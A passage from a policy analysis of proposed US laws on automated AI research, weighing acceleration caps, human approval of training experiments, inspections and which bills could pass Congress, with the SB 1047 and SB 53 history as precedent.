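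A limit on how much AI speeds up research would address the danger more directly, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have advanced without AI. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress 67 percent faster (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI caused only half of the increase, the figure would be 33 percent (2 ÷ 1.5). With a legal limit of 50 percent, Anthropic would be guilty of a crime under the first estimate but not the second.

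The most workable approach would be to require a named employee to approve every significant training experiment, every change to how a new model is rewarded, and every decision to use a new model to do research. Inspectors could check these approvals against the records companies already keep of what runs on their chips. A company that let agents start experiments without approval would be breaking a clear rule, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove how much the agents sped up the research.

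Genuine approval would also slow the feedback loop. If agents propose 1,000 experiments and a researcher spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, however quickly the agents can run the experiments. The obvious way around the rule is to approve everything without reading it. Congress could discourage this by limiting how many approvals one person may give in a day and protecting employees who report abuses.

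Inspectors would need access to companies' internal systems, because this kind of research happens long before any public release. California has made a small start by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Congress could assign the inspections to CAISI, which already has technical staff, or to the Energy Department, as S. 2938 would. Either agency would need far more people and the legal power to demand records.

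The law would also have to specify when companies had "better control". If it left that decision to the president, a president who opposed the ban could declare the condition met on the first day.

### Which parts could pass?

Requirements for audits and incident reports have the best chance of becoming law. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties, and both requirements overlap with the monitoring that the Sanders and Casar bill would give its new department. Democrats could offer Republicans preemption that covers only the safety of the largest models.

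Mandatory testing before release also has a realistic chance of becoming law. Hashim predicts that a bill requiring tough safety standards, and testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the president hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028.

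That timetable looks too optimistic. Hashim wrote on the morning after the election, and his forecast requires Trump to reverse a position he had defended at the United Nations six weeks earlier. Newton draws a less encouraging comparison with social media, which Congress has debated since 2016 without passing meaningful regulation. In 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor.

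A commitment to seek international agreements might pass more easily, since it would cost companies nothing and leave the president free to do very little. Congress could make that commitment by adding a sentence to the annual defense bill. A temporary limit on recursive self-improvement has a small chance of passing, but another incident like the one in July could quickly raise it.

The remaining parts have no realistic chance of becoming law while Trump is president, including the permanent ban, the pause at 10^25 operations, the department, the 20-year sentences and the corporate death penalty. Even a Democratic president in 2029 would probably start with something milder.

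All of these measures could be delayed because many committees have jurisdiction over AI. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a single committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Congress created a similar joint committee for nuclear energy in 1946 and let it write legislation. Creating one for AI is among the few steps the new majority could take without Trump's signature.

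### What a failed bill can still do

Even if a bill never gets a vote, lawmakers can reuse its wording in one that does. Casar already uses the September bill to explain how his narrower ban would work, and he and Sanders took much of their definition of superintelligence from S. 2938.

Sanders also wanted to influence the 2028 campaign, but there is little evidence that he has. Newsom and Moore acted after he announced the bill on 3 September but before he introduced it, and the summer's hacking incidents gave them enough reason to act without it. Khanna announced his temporary ban six days after the bill was introduced, which suggests some influence, though he was already worried about AI before then.

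A permanent ban with 20-year sentences can make mandatory testing look modest, but it can also give opponents an easier target. Reason's article of 19 November begins with Casar's narrow proposal, then spends most of its criticism on the larger bill, treating its vague definitions as a sign of what the next Congress will produce. Casar invited that by using the larger bill's text to explain his new proposal.

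The closest precedent for narrowing an AI bill so that it can pass comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise him. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the experts' report. He kept the requirements for safety plans and incident reports but dropped the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.
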